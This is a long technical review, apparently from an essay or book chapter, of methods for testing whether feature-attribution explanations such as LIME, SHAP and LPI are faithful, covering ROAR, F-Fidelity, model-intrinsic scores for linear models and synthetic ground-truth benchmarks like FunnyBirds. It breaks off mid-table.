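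That last possibility is a serious weakness. Suppose the logistic regression had a fourth feature, d, that always equals a and has a weight of 0. If we remove a and retrain, the new model can give d a weight of 3 and predict as well as before. Under ROAR, a would then appear unimportant, although the original model relied on it and ignored d. Hooker and colleagues expect to detect redundancy from a sharp drop in performance once every copy is gone, but that wouldn't show which copy the original model used. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly treats ROAR more as an indicator of the dataset's key features than as a measurement of the particular model.

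Hooker and colleagues' experiment validating ROAR arguably illustrates this objection. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained any signal about the label, and fitted a linear model. Then they removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a failure of ordinary deletion. With retraining, accuracy fell only once they began removing the informative features.

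But their formula also gives all 16 features a shared source of noise, typically about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model can estimate this noise from the 12 features without signal and subtract it from the other four, so least squares will generally assign nonzero weights to those 12. The original model therefore did rely on them, and ordinary deletion correctly showed a loss. ROAR correctly identified which features contain information about the label, which is different from identifying which features the model used.

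The pattern of removal can also distort ROAR scores. Zheng and colleagues report that Rong and colleagues found that the positions of the removed pixels can reveal the class. If an explainer always selects the bird, for example, the new network may learn to recognize the bird-shaped hole. Accuracy then stays high, so the explainer scores badly even though it found the right pixels.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing an explanation without using the model or the data can often improve its ROAR score. Such processing can't add information about the model, so a better score alone isn't evidence that an explanation is more informative. They attribute the problem to a bias in ROAR toward blurry explanations. This casts some doubt on the 2018 ranking of explainers. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their top two explainers seemed to remove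 whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels, and this difference in shape may explain part of the top two's advantage.

### Repairs that don't retrain for every explainer

Rong and colleagues replaced ROAR with ROAD, which keeps the original model and fills in the removed pixels by noisy linear imputation, which estimates them from other pixels and adds noise. *H-Sets* uses ROAD because it produces fewer off-distribution images than plain deletion and doesn't require retraining. At least one criticism of ROAR also applies to ROAD, since Song and colleagues found the same association with blurriness. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) goes further than filling in pixels and regenerates the input without the removed content. It also deletes the same amount of content at random to check whether the deletion itself reveals information.

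F-Fidelity, a measure by Zheng and colleagues, requires retraining only once. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, so the training doesn't depend on any explainer. The tester then removes a random part of each explanation, but never more of the input than was missing during fine-tuning, so that the amount removed stays within the range the copy has learned to handle.

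The test of F-Fidelity replaced increasing proportions of explanations from established explainers with noise, on the assumption that more noise makes an explanation worse. A sound measure should recover this order, giving a rank correlation of −1 in the removal test. On explanations from the explainer Grad-CAM for the CIFAR-100 image dataset, F-Fidelity had a correlation of −0.60. Ordinary removal had 0.81 and ROAR had 0.99, so both tended to rank the noisier explanations above the cleaner ones. On a dataset of sentiment-labeled sentences, however, ordinary removal already recovered the order perfectly, so the off-distribution problem seems to matter much more in some settings than in others.

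These results are good evidence that F-Fidelity can detect damage to an explanation, but weaker evidence that the undamaged explanation was accurate, because adding noise to a poor explanation may also make it worse. The fine-tuned copy is also a different model from the original, although it is probably more similar to it than a network trained from scratch would be.

The most direct way around this objection is to train the model itself on inputs with missing parts, so that the tester can query the same model that people use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposed this for language models that learn by filling in hidden words. Their training usually hides only 12% or 15% of the words, but a removal measure may hide any number of them, from none to all. The paper's method changes the final stage of training so that the model can handle any combination of hidden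 words, and adds a statistical test for whether the altered inputs are still in-distribution.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea to all of training. They argue that an explanation is faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model (agreement) and the model's training covered the altered inputs (validity). Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore text with any proportion of its words hidden, so it learns to treat a hidden word as absent. They measure a word's contribution as the drop in the model's raw score for its output when a mask hides that word.

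Training the model on inputs with random gaps seems to be the best available answer to the off-distribution problem, and it may reduce performance only modestly. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. However, training on random gaps doesn't guarantee sensible behavior on the gaps an explainer selects, such as every informative word in a sentence. The approach also gives up the main attraction of removal measures, their ability to work on any model. A bank with an ordinary credit model would have to retrain it before testing any explanations, and the results would describe the retrained model instead of the one that made its past decisions.

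## The case for reading true contributions from interpretable models

A removal measure infers a feature's contribution from the model's output on altered inputs. Some models are so simple that this inference is unnecessary. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, states that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) used this idea to test LIME, SHAP and LPI, comparing the techniques' scores on linear additive models with the terms of the models' formulas.

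Amir Hossein Akhavan Rahnama, Judith Bütepage, Pierre Geurts and Henrik Boström had already tried the test in their 2021 preprint. The later article came out online in 2023 and in the journal's 2024 volume, and its results differ noticeably from the preprint's.

### The argument

If a model computes its output by adding one term per feature, then each term is what that feature contributed. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues argue that calling these terms the true contributions is not arbitrary, even though infinitely many lists of numbers have the same total, because only this list contains the numbers the model actually adds.

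Judging an explanation then requires no altered inputs, baseline value or retraining, and the model's mistakes can't distort the ground truth. If the explainer's scores differ from the model's terms, the explainer must be at fault. For this reason, Rahnama again claims, in a blog post about the article, that the method avoids the blame problem.

The explainer still queries the model on altered inputs. In these experiments, LIME and SHAP each used 5,000 artificial samples per explanation, and LPI used one altered copy of the instance for each row of the training data. Many of these inputs may be off-distribution, but they affect only the explanation, not the standard used to judge it. They are also less of a problem here than with a neural network, because a logistic regression applies the same weights to every input, so its log odds can't become erratic far from the data.

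Rahnama and colleagues illustrate the advantage over removal with a logistic regression trained on a thousand synthetic instances, labeled by the rule 2x₀ − x₁ plus noise. The model used both features and classified 98% of its test data correctly. But when they replaced each feature with its average, the second feature seemed to make no difference for most instances. The comparison may be slightly biased against removal, since they seem to have recorded changes in probability, which barely changes when the model is confident.

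### Deriving the true contributions

The 2024 article calls the terms of the model's formula model-intrinsic additive scores, or MIAS. For linear regression, they require no derivation. The model's output is

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

and the MIAS of feature j is its weight times its value, wⱼxⱼ. The intercept w₀ belongs to no feature.

Logistic regression takes one more step, because it puts a sum of this kind through a curve to get a probability. If s is the sum, the probability of class c is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the probability of the complement is 1 − p = e^(−s)/(1 + e^(−s)). Dividing the first by the second leaves e^s, and taking the logarithm leaves s:

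log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ

The log odds are therefore a plain sum, and the MIAS is again weight times value. For the logistic regression in the earlier sections, these products are the scores of 3, 4 and 5. The explainers had to explain the log odds too, which was easy because the LIME and SHAP software accepts any function.

Gaussian naive Bayes is a classifier that describes each feature by one normal distribution per class. It is "naive" because it assumes that the features are independent within a class. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of class c as

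P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x)

Dividing this by the same expression for the complement cancels P(x). Under the independence assumption, P(x | c) is a product of one normal density per feature, so the logarithm turns it into a sum. The log odds are then a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' overall frequencies, plus this term for each feature:

log(density of xⱼ in class c / density of xⱼ in the complement)

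That term is the feature's MIAS. Writing out the normal densities, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ for class c and μ₀ and σ₀ for the complement, gives

log(σ₀/σ₁) + (xⱼ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) − (xⱼ − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²)

Suppose a feature averages 2 in class c and 0 in the complement, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and that the instance has the value 2. The first part is log 1 = 0, the second is 4/2 = 2, and the third is 0, so the contribution is 2. This means the density at this value is e², or about 7.4, times as high in class c as in the complement. A value of 1, halfway between the means, would contribute 0, and a value of 0 would contribute −2.

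The contribution is a straight line when the standard deviations are equal, here 2x − 2, and a curve when they are not. If class c had a standard deviation of 2 in this example, the value 2 would contribute about 1.3 and the value −4 about 2.8. The value −4 counts in favor of class c even though it is closer to the other class's mean, because the wider distribution has a higher density there. The article describes all three models as "linear additive", but naive Bayes is often additive without being linear.

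The straight-line case also casts some doubt on the claim that there is only one true list. A logistic regression with a weight of 2 and an intercept of −2 computes the same log odds, but its MIAS for the value 2 is 4 instead of 2, because the −2 is now part of the intercept.

### Scoring an explanation

The scoring algorithm takes a trained model, an explainer and one test instance:

1. Run the explainer on the model's output for the instance, using the log odds if the model is a classifier.
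2. Compute the MIAS from the model's parameters and the instance's values.
3. Drop the signs from both lists.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between them.

The average over all test instances is the explainer's accuracy for that model and dataset. Both papers prefer rank correlation to other similarity metrics, partly because it allows a comparison with LPI, whose scores have a different scale and meaning.

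For example, an explanation that gives the removal effects from the earlier model, (3, 4, 0.5), ranks b first, a second and c third, while the MIAS, (3, 4, 5), ranks c first, b second and a third. For three features, the rank correlation is 1 minus a quarter of the summed squared differences in rank. The differences are 1, 1 and 2, so the score is 1 − 6/4 = −0.5. The weights, (3, 2, 1), rank the features in the opposite order from the MIAS and score −1.

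Because the test drops the signs, an explanation of (−3, −4, −5) gets a perfect score even though it has the direction of every contribution wrong. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues drop the signs because explainers usually present features in order of absolute score.

### The 2021 preprint

The preprint tested the three explainers on 20 classification datasets, including medical records, bank customers, banknotes and Titanic passengers. The experimenters standardized the numerical features, which means rescaling each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They one-hot encoded the categorical features, which means replacing each with a set of columns, one per category, that contain 1 if the instance belongs to the category and 0 otherwise. The average rank correlations with the true contributions were:

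| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.55 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |

LPI came first for both models. The results varied greatly between datasets. For logistic regression, SHAP scored 0.898 on the banknote data and −0.301 on the travel insurance data.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues were surprised by LPI's success, since it doesn't try to split the prediction into parts that add up, and they left the reason as an open question. For logistic regression, their own formulas answer it. Replacing feature j with the value from another row changes the log odds by wⱼ times the difference between the two values. Averaged over all rows, the change is

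wⱼ(average of xⱼ − xⱼ)

Standardizing makes the average 0, which leaves −wⱼxⱼ. This is the MIAS with the sign reversed, and the scoring ignores signs. On a linear function, LPI's scores add up to the average output minus the prediction being explained, so its success there is not a case of a non-additive method doing well.

But this answer implies that LPI's rank correlation should be 1, or very close to it, on a two-class dataset with only standardized numerical features. The preprint has five such datasets, and LPI's scores on them range from 0.552 to 0.803. Exact Shapley values, which for a linear function are the weight times the feature's distance from its average, should also have scored 1, but SHAP's results range from 0.244 to 0.898. SHAP's shortfall might be explained by the reference data it uses to represent missing features, since its estimate depends on them, but LPI's is harder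 to explain.

Either the experiments differed from the published description, or the results depend on something about the data that neither version mentions. This weakens the claim that any error comes from the explainer. Reading the true contributions from the formula rules out the model as the source of a bad score, but an experimenter's mistake or an undocumented setting can still cause one.

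### The 2024 article

The article kept the 20 classification datasets and added 20 regression datasets, on which the researchers explained linear regressions. They expected an accurate explainer to average above 0.7, and not below 0.5.

On linear regression, LIME averaged 0.885, SHAP 0.92 and LPI 0.677. LIME and SHAP passed on every dataset, with lowest scores of 0.747 and 0.845. LPI was much less even. It had the best score on six datasets, including 0.994 or more on four that simulate a robot arm, but got only −0.105 on a dataset about earthquakes. (Another table in the article gives averages of 0.904 for LIME and 0.507 for LPI, but the averages here are the ones that follow from the results for each dataset.)

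The classifiers produced much worse results:

| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

LIME reached 0.7 on only five of the 20 datasets for each classifier. SHAP reached it on four for logistic regression and two for naive Bayes. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that these explainers' explanations of classifiers can't yet be trusted for high-stakes decisions.

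LIME now led on logistic regression and SHAP on naive Bayes, whereas LPI had led on both in the preprint. These leads mean very little, because a Friedman test, which compares the explainers' rankings across datasets, found no significant difference for either classifier (p-values of about 0.83). For linear regression the difference was significant (p = 0.032), and a follow-up test traced it to SHAP's advantage over LPI.

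Accuracy also varies widely between instances of the same dataset, which the averages don't show. On Adult, a census dataset about income, LIME's accuracy ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest. Rahnama and colleagues argue that explainers therefore need a way to detect when they can't explain a prediction accurately, and should then give no explanation.

The article suggests that the contrast between regression and classification may arise because LIME and SHAP use linear regressions to explain probabilities, or because classifiers have more complex decision boundaries. Neither reason seems to apply to logistic regression. The explainers received log odds instead of probabilities, and the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, just like the output of a linear regression. The two kinds of model therefore cannot be distinguished from their outputs alone. The reasons fit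 naive Bayes better, since its contributions can be curved.

### Why the scores fell

Both versions used the same 20 classification datasets, so we can compare their scores directly. On some datasets, the scores fell sharply. On Audit, a dataset for detecting fraudulent firms, the best score for logistic regression fell from 0.703, achieved by LPI, to 0.075, achieved by LIME. LPI's score fell to 0.029.

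The article takes the 0.075 to mean that even the best explainer couldn't rank the important features correctly for 10% of the instances. That is a mistake, because an average correlation isn't a share of instances. A score of 0.075 could come from explanations that are all nearly unrelated to the truth or from a mix of very good and very bad ones.

The papers do state some changes in the set-up:

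- The preprint tuned each logistic regression over 10 trials, and the article used 100.
- On two-class datasets, the preprint explained the class labeled as one, and the article explained whichever class the model predicted.

Neither change can account for the fall. Only logistic regression was tuned, but the scores for naive Bayes fell just as far. The extra tuning also barely changed the logistic regressions' performance, and the one trained on Audit classified 99% of its test data correctly in both versions. Switching the explained class in a two-class dataset reverses the sign of the log odds, and so of every contribution and every score. Signs don't affect the scoring, so the result should stay the same.

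The results for individual datasets contain a better clue. Six of the 20 have no categorical features, and LPI has identical scores on all six in the two versions, to three decimal places. The other 14 do have categorical features, and all the large falls are among them. Averaging the published scores separately for the two groups makes the pattern clear:

| Model and datasets | Version | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
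|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 6 without categorical features | 2021 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| | 2024 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression, 14 with categorical features | 2021 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| | 2024 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes, 6 without categorical features | 2021 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| | 2024 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Naive Bayes, 14 with categorical features | 2021 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
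| | 2024 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

So the experimenters probably changed how they handled categorical features. The naive Bayes results support this. On the six datasets without categorical features, the models classified the test data equally well in the preprint and the article, but on several of the others they did far worse in the article. The model for travel insurance fell from 95.3% accuracy to 7%, and the one for Seismic, a dataset about hazards in coal mines, fell from 83.7% to 42%. The researchers tuned nothing in naive Bayes, so the most likely cause is that the models received different data.

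Both papers state that they one-hot encoded the categorical features. A normal distribution fits a column of zeros and ones badly, which may explain why the article's naive Bayes models are poor. Perhaps the preprint actually used a different encoding, such as a single number per category, but this is a guess because the article doesn't mention the fall in the scores.

### Categorical features

In the article, explanations of both classifiers became less accurate as the number of categorical features in a dataset increased. This was partly supported by a synthetic experiment that started with 40 numerical features and turned more and more of them into one-hot encoded categories. Accuracy fell for all three explainers on linear regression, slightly for LIME and SHAP on logistic regression, and for SHAP on naive Bayes.

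This could also explain why linear regression looked so much easier than logistic regression. On the six classification datasets without categorical features, LIME averaged 0.84 for logistic regression, close to its 0.885 for linear regression. SHAP averaged 0.68, further from its 0.92 for linear regression, mainly because of two poor results. The type of feature may well have mattered more than the type of model, but the article reports the number of categorical features only for its classification datasets, so we can't tell whether the regression datasets had any.

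At least part of the effect seems to arise because MIAS gives a score of 0 to any category that the instance doesn't belong to. The column for that category contains 0, so weight times value is 0, whatever the weight. Suppose a logistic regression has one column for smokers, with a weight of 1, and one for non-smokers, with a weight of −1, and that 80% of the people in the data don't smoke. For a non-smoker, MIAS gives the smoker column 0 and the non-smoker column −1. LPI gives the smoker column 1 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.2 and the non-smoker column −1 × (0.8 − 1) = 0.2. LPI therefore ranks the two columns equally, as exact Shapley values would, while MIAS gives them very different scores.

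LPI has correctly calculated here how the log odds would change on average if each column took its value from someone else. The disagreement is over whether the smoker column contributes nothing when the person is a non-smoker. With many categories, each instance has many of these zeros, so the rank correlation can be very low even when the explainer has made no mistake.

### Correlated features and sample size

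Earlier researchers had used synthetic examples to argue that correlated features make local explanations less accurate. The 2024 article found the opposite for both classifiers. LIME and SHAP were more accurate on datasets with more pairs of features whose correlation exceeded 0.75. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that correlation did not reduce accuracy because their models contain no interactions between features. That is plausible, since each feature's term in an additive model does not depend on the other features' values.

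The article doesn't explain why correlation would help. A simpler possibility is that datasets with many correlated pairs tend to have mostly numerical features, and the explainers did better on such datasets. The article examines each factor separately, with one point per dataset, so it can't distinguish the effect of correlation from that of numerical features.

Drawing more samples did not always improve the explanations either. For the classifiers, accuracy rose up to 5,000 samples, but at 7,000 it fell sharply on two datasets, one about donors and one about personal loans. SHAP's accuracy on linear regression was the same at every sample size. The experimenters chose 5,000 because it gave the highest average accuracy, so the main results, if anything, slightly favor LIME and SHAP.

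They borrow an explanation for the fall at 7,000 samples from the 2018 study of locality in LIME. A larger sample may cover a wider region around the instance, making the local explanation resemble a global one. This can't explain the fall for logistic regression, whose log odds have the same slope everywhere. An explainer that fits a line to them should recover the same weights however wide the region is. The published set-up therefore doesn't account for the fall at larger samples either.

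### Model performance

Other researchers had suggested that explanations are more accurate when the model predicts well. The article tested this with 20 variants of each model on synthetic data, and the classifiers that predicted better did get more accurate explanations. On the real datasets, this held for naive Bayes, but the relationship was reversed for logistic regression.

If MIAS works as intended, a model's performance shouldn't matter much. The scores describe what the model computed, whether or not its prediction was right, and an explainer can describe a bad formula as accurately as a good one. Yet Rahnama and colleagues attribute the low explanation scores for logistic regression on the HR and Titanic datasets to the models' poor performance. The method was supposed to make it unnecessary to blame the model for a bad explanation.

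Their results don't support the attribution very well either. The logistic regressions for HR and Titanic classified 78% and 79% of their test data correctly. The one for Haberman, a dataset on survival after breast cancer surgery, classified only 66% correctly, the lowest of all 20, but LIME scored 0.695 on it and LPI 0.708. The model for Attrition, a dataset on employees leaving their jobs, made no errors on its test data, but no explainer scored above 0.05. Haberman has three features, all numerical, while Attrition has 17 categorical features, more than any other dataset.

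## The case for building the truth into synthetic data

Researchers can read each feature's contribution from a model's formula only if the model is simple enough to have a readable one. To test explanations of a neural network, they can instead write the rule that decides the labels in the data and compare the explanations with that rule. If the rule uses two of ten features and an explanation gives its highest scores to the other eight, researchers can tell that something has gone wrong without being able to read the network.

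Synthetic data also lets an experimenter vary one property, such as the correlation between features, while keeping the others fixed. On the real datasets in the previous section, it was hard to separate the effect of correlated features from that of categorical ones, because each dataset mixed the two differently. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated several datasets with chosen properties to test local explainers on models built from decision trees.

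With synthetic data, the experimenter also knows exactly how the features are distributed. Removal measures have to replace a removed feature with something, and on real data the choice is partly guesswork. The datasets in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) have known distributions, so a tester can work out which values a missing feature could take, and how often, given the other features. The tester can then compare explanations with ground-truth Shapley values. According to Rahnama and colleagues, the experiments on these datasets showed that LIME, SHAP and a third explainer, MAPLE, fail when many features are uninformative.

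### Guidotti's derivative at the decision boundary

A rule like "only the first two features matter" gives the same truth for every instance, which is a weak test of a local explanation. Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, proposed generating classifiers whose reasons are available by design. His method for feature scores, Seneca-RC, can give each instance its own list:

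1. Generate a formula from the features, using operations such as powers, sines and cosines.
2. Put an instance in one class if the formula's value is positive and in the other class if it isn't.
3. Find the point on the decision boundary, where the value is 0, that lies nearest to the explained instance.
4. Take the formula's derivative with respect to each feature at that point. These derivatives are the true scores.

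For example, suppose the formula is a² + b − 1 and the instance is a = 2, b = 0.5. The value is 3.5, which is positive, and the nearest point on the boundary is a = 1, b = 0. The derivatives are 2a and 1, so the true scores at that point are 2 for a and 1 for b. At the instance itself, the scores would have been 4 and 1.

Using the derivatives at the boundary has an advantage, because the labels determine where the boundary lies and nothing else about the formula. If we multiply the formula by 1 + a², which is always positive, every instance keeps its class. The derivatives at the instance change from (4, 1) to (34, 5), so a now counts for 6.8 times as much as b instead of 4 times. At the boundary point they change from (2, 1) to (4, 2), so the proportions stay the same. This holds for smooth formulas in general, because the derivatives at the boundary form a vector perpendicular to it, as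 long as they aren't all zero. The proportions between Guidotti's scores should therefore hold for any smooth model with the same boundary.

### Using the formula as the classifier or only as a source of labels

In the abstract, Guidotti describes the generated formula as the classifier, so the explainer explains the formula and no model is trained. Other researchers use such a formula only to label data, then train a separate model and explain that. The software library teex, which re-implements the method, labels the data for them. According to its tutorial, *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, Guidotti didn't originally conceive the method as a way to generate data.

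*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) uses both designs. It explains the ready-made functions in Guidotti's benchmarks. Three older synthetic datasets have no such functions, so for those it trains ensembles of decision trees and explains the ensembles' predictions.

Akhavan Rahnama includes Guidotti's method among those with the blame problem, because a trained model may not follow the formula. That criticism is fair if the experimenter trains a model. If the formula is itself the classifier, the problem doesn't arise, and the method is much closer to reading contributions from an interpretable model. The only difference is that the experimenter invents the model instead of fitting it to data.

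*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) also spans the two categories. It constructs additive models with a chosen size, sparsity, nonlinearity and degree of interaction, and also trains additive models, including neural networks built so that their contributions can be read directly.

The drawback of using the formula as the classifier is that the evaluation no longer tests explanations of a trained black box. Guidotti's formulas can be much more complicated than a logistic regression, but nobody would deploy one to make predictions.

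### Why the truth for 2x₀ − x₁ is reported as [1, −1]

The logistic regression from the previous section was trained on labels from 2x₀ − x₁ plus noise. Akhavan Rahnama reports Guidotti's true scores for it as [1, −1] for every instance, and explains that they don't vary because the derivatives are constant. The derivatives of 2x₀ − x₁ are constant, but they equal [2, −1] rather than the reported [1, −1].

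His paper doesn't explain the difference. Rescaling the list so that its lowest score becomes −1 and its highest becomes 1 would turn [2, −1] into [1, −1], and so would keeping only the signs. The difference could also be a mistake.

He takes the mismatch between [1, −1] and the trained model as evidence that the model didn't follow the labeling rule. But even a logistic regression that had learned the rule perfectly would have weights in the ratio 2 to −1, which don't match [1, −1]. The mismatch may therefore come from the scaling of the ground truth, not from what the model learned.

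Scaling causes a worse problem in teex. Its code approximates the nearest boundary point by finding the closest sampled instance of the opposite class, then the instance of the original class closest to that one, and takes the derivatives there. It then rescales each feature separately across all the instances being explained, so that the feature's lowest score becomes −1 and its highest becomes 1. If a feature's derivative is the same everywhere, the code returns 1 regardless of sign. For 2x₀ − x₁ it would give [1, 1], so [1, −1] can't have come from teex.

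Under this scaling, an instance's ground-truth scores also depend on which other instances are in the batch. The tutorial's first instance has scores of 1, 1, 0.1897 and −0.3012 when teex explains it with the whole dataset of 100. It gets 1, 1, 1 and −1 when explained with nine others, and 1 for all four features when explained alone, so the fourth feature goes from counting fully against the class to counting fully for it. The tutorial warns that the scaling uses the instances being explained, but the result of comparing an explainer with these scores still depends partly on the batch.

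### Benchmark datasets with rules fixed in advance

Most synthetic benchmarks work more simply than Guidotti's. Chen, Song, Wainwright and Jordan (2018) used several that others have since adopted. Akhavan Rahnama describes them as follows, with features drawn from normal distributions:

- In XOR, an instance with ten features is more likely to belong to class 1 the larger the product of its first two features. The other eight are irrelevant.
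- In orange skin, class 1 becomes more likely as the sum of the squares of the first four features rises, so it tends to contain the instances far from the center.
- In the nonlinear additive dataset, the first four features each add a differently shaped term, such as a sine or an absolute value.
- In switch, the first feature comes from one of two distributions, centered at 3 and −3. Under the first, features 2 to 5 decide the label by the orange-skin rule. Under the second, features 6 to 9 decide it by the nonlinear additive rule.

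The first three rules pick out the same features for every instance. Akhavan Rahnama objects that this is not really a local truth. In XOR, for example, if an instance's first two features are 3 and 0.1, raising the first by 0.1 increases their product by 0.01, while raising the second by 0.1 increases it by 0.3. The second feature matters thirty times as much for this instance, at least for small changes, but an explanation that showed this would score worse against a truth that lists the two as equally important.

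Switch avoids this to some extent, because different instances have different relevant features. Akhavan Rahnama objects that the two distributions of the first feature overlap around 0, where features 2 to 9 could all count as important. This seems a minor problem, because if each distribution has a standard deviation of 1, only about one instance in 740 falls on the wrong side of 0. A bigger problem is that the first feature decides which rule applies. A model has to use it, so an explanation that gives it a high score may well be right.

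The OpenXAI benchmark includes a dataset designed to improve on these. Its instances form separate clusters, and a random mask for each cluster determines which features affect the label there. The features are independent and the clusters don't overlap, which its designers consider better suited to local explanations. But Akhavan Rahnama found a cluster whose mask ignores the horizontal feature even though the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates instances by that feature. The network may still be correct, because a model must identify an instance's cluster before it can apply the right mask, and it can only do so from the instance's position. A feature that doesn't affect the label within a cluster can therefore still be essential for identifying that cluster.

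One of the older datasets in *Explanations Go Linear*, ssin-2c, comes from Cortez and Embrechts (2013). Its formula adds sine curves of the features, with the weight halving from each feature to the next. Cortez and Embrechts supplied only a ranking of the features, which *Explanations Go Linear* converted into the scores 4, 2, 1 and 0 and used as the ground truth for every test instance.

### When the model learns a different rule

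All of these benchmarks rely on the trained model using the features as the experimenter intended. Rahnama and colleagues cite Faber and colleagues (2021) for the objection that nothing guarantees this, which is how the blame problem arises with synthetic data.

A logistic regression trained on XOR, for example, can only add up one term per feature, so it can't represent a product. Because the features are centered on 0, it will learn weights close to 0 and predict about the same probability for every input. A faithful explanation would give every feature little importance, but it would be scored as wrong on the benchmark for missing the first two features.

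That failure is easy to catch, because the model also predicts badly. A failure is harder to notice when the model predicts well for an unintended reason. Suppose a rule assigns patients to a risk group by body weight, and the data also includes waist size, which rises and falls with weight. A neural network might rely mostly on waist size and still classify nearly everyone correctly. An explainer that reports this reliance loses points, while one that wrongly credits body weight gets a perfect score.

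Akhavan Rahnama holds that an explanation must be true to the model, not to the process that generated the data, and cites Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee's *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) for this principle. By that standard, comparing explanations with the labeling rule tests the wrong thing whenever the model differs from that rule.

Testers who use synthetic data can reduce this problem considerably by making the features independent, so that no feature can stand in for another, and by accepting only models that classify new instances almost perfectly. A model that meets both conditions must have nearly the same decision boundary as the rule. If the tester also uses Guidotti's derivatives at the boundary and compares only their proportions, the model should agree with the truth fairly well, for the reason given earlier.

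These precautions aren't enough for every benchmark. Scores such as 4, 2 and 1 are the formula's weights, and we can't conclude from a model's accurate labels that it has anything corresponding to them. Tree ensembles are difficult even at the boundary, because their output is a series of flat steps. However well they classify, the derivative of that output is 0 almost everywhere and undefined at the edges of the steps.

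### FunnyBirds and truth by intervention

The alternative is to keep the synthetic data but take the ground truth from the trained model. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth did this for images with FunnyBirds (2023), a dataset of artificial birds. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extended the design to silhouettes, time series and tabular data. Guidotti also devised the 2021 method.

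Each FunnyBirds image has six parts: beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body. The parts come in different shapes and colors, and a class is a particular combination of them. There are 50 classes, far fewer than the possible combinations. To find the true contribution of a part, the experimenter removes it, fills in the background that was behind it, and subtracts the model's new output from the old one:

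g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

This is the same subtraction that a removal measure uses, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give the same formula for the way many explainers estimate importance. So the truth comes from querying the model on altered inputs. An explainer that removed each part in turn and reported the change would get a perfect score by definition.

Synthetic images make the answers to those queries much more trustworthy. In a real photograph, nobody knows what was behind the bird, and the altered picture may be off-distribution. The program that draws the FunnyBirds images can draw the missing background, and the training data includes birds with one or more parts missing, so the altered image is an ordinary input for this model.

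The design also avoids the problem of unlearned rules. If the network ignores the beak, removing it doesn't change the output, so the beak's true contribution is 0, whatever the experimenter intended. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore argue that the model doesn't have to be accurate. Their time-series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, on a measure that combines the precision and completeness of predictions and has a maximum of 1.

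Overlapping evidence remains a problem. Suppose a bird's beak and tail each identify its class, and the network would recognize it from either. Removing only one of them leaves the output unchanged, so both have a true contribution of 0 even though the network uses both. With 50 classes chosen from many more possible combinations, some classes probably have more identifying parts than the network needs. In-distribution training cannot fix this, because the network's answers are already reliable and the problem comes from removing one part at a time.

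### Silhouettes, time series and tables

To make the silhouettes, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduced each bird to white pixels on a black background. They dropped three classes that differed from others only in color, which left 47, and fine-tuned a standard image network on about 47,000 pictures. They removed a part by setting its pixels to 0. Every pixel in a part gets the part's full score, so an explanation that concentrated on the tip of the beak would score lower even if the network used only the tip.

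For the time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded its distance from the bird's center at up to 1,251 steps. To remove a part, they erased it from the picture and traced the outline again, measuring from the original center so that the two series would line up. That alone doesn't seem enough, because removing the wings changes the length of the outline and shifts the later steps. Removing a part that lies wholly inside the outline, as an eye might, leaves the series unchanged, so that part gets a contribution of 0.

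The tabular version has no parts to remove. Each feature takes one of 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the experimenter lowers one feature by a single level, or 0.01, and records the change in output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested this on three features labeled by ssin-2c:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The neural network was trained on about 4 million instances. The grid has only 101³ points, or about 1.03 million, so if the instances cover it evenly, the training data included practically every possible input, including the altered ones. The experiment therefore avoids the off-distribution problem almost entirely, but it is also very unlike any real table. The one gap is at the edge of the grid, where about 3% of the points have a feature that is already 0 and can't be lowered.

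### How nine explainers scored

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine explainers, counting two versions of T-SHAP separately, though not all on every kind of data. Their similarity measure takes the smaller of the true score and the explainer's score for each feature and adds these up. A perfect explanation gets 1. The averages were:

| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
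| Gradient | 0.378 | | 0.980 |
| LORE | | | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | | 0.636 |
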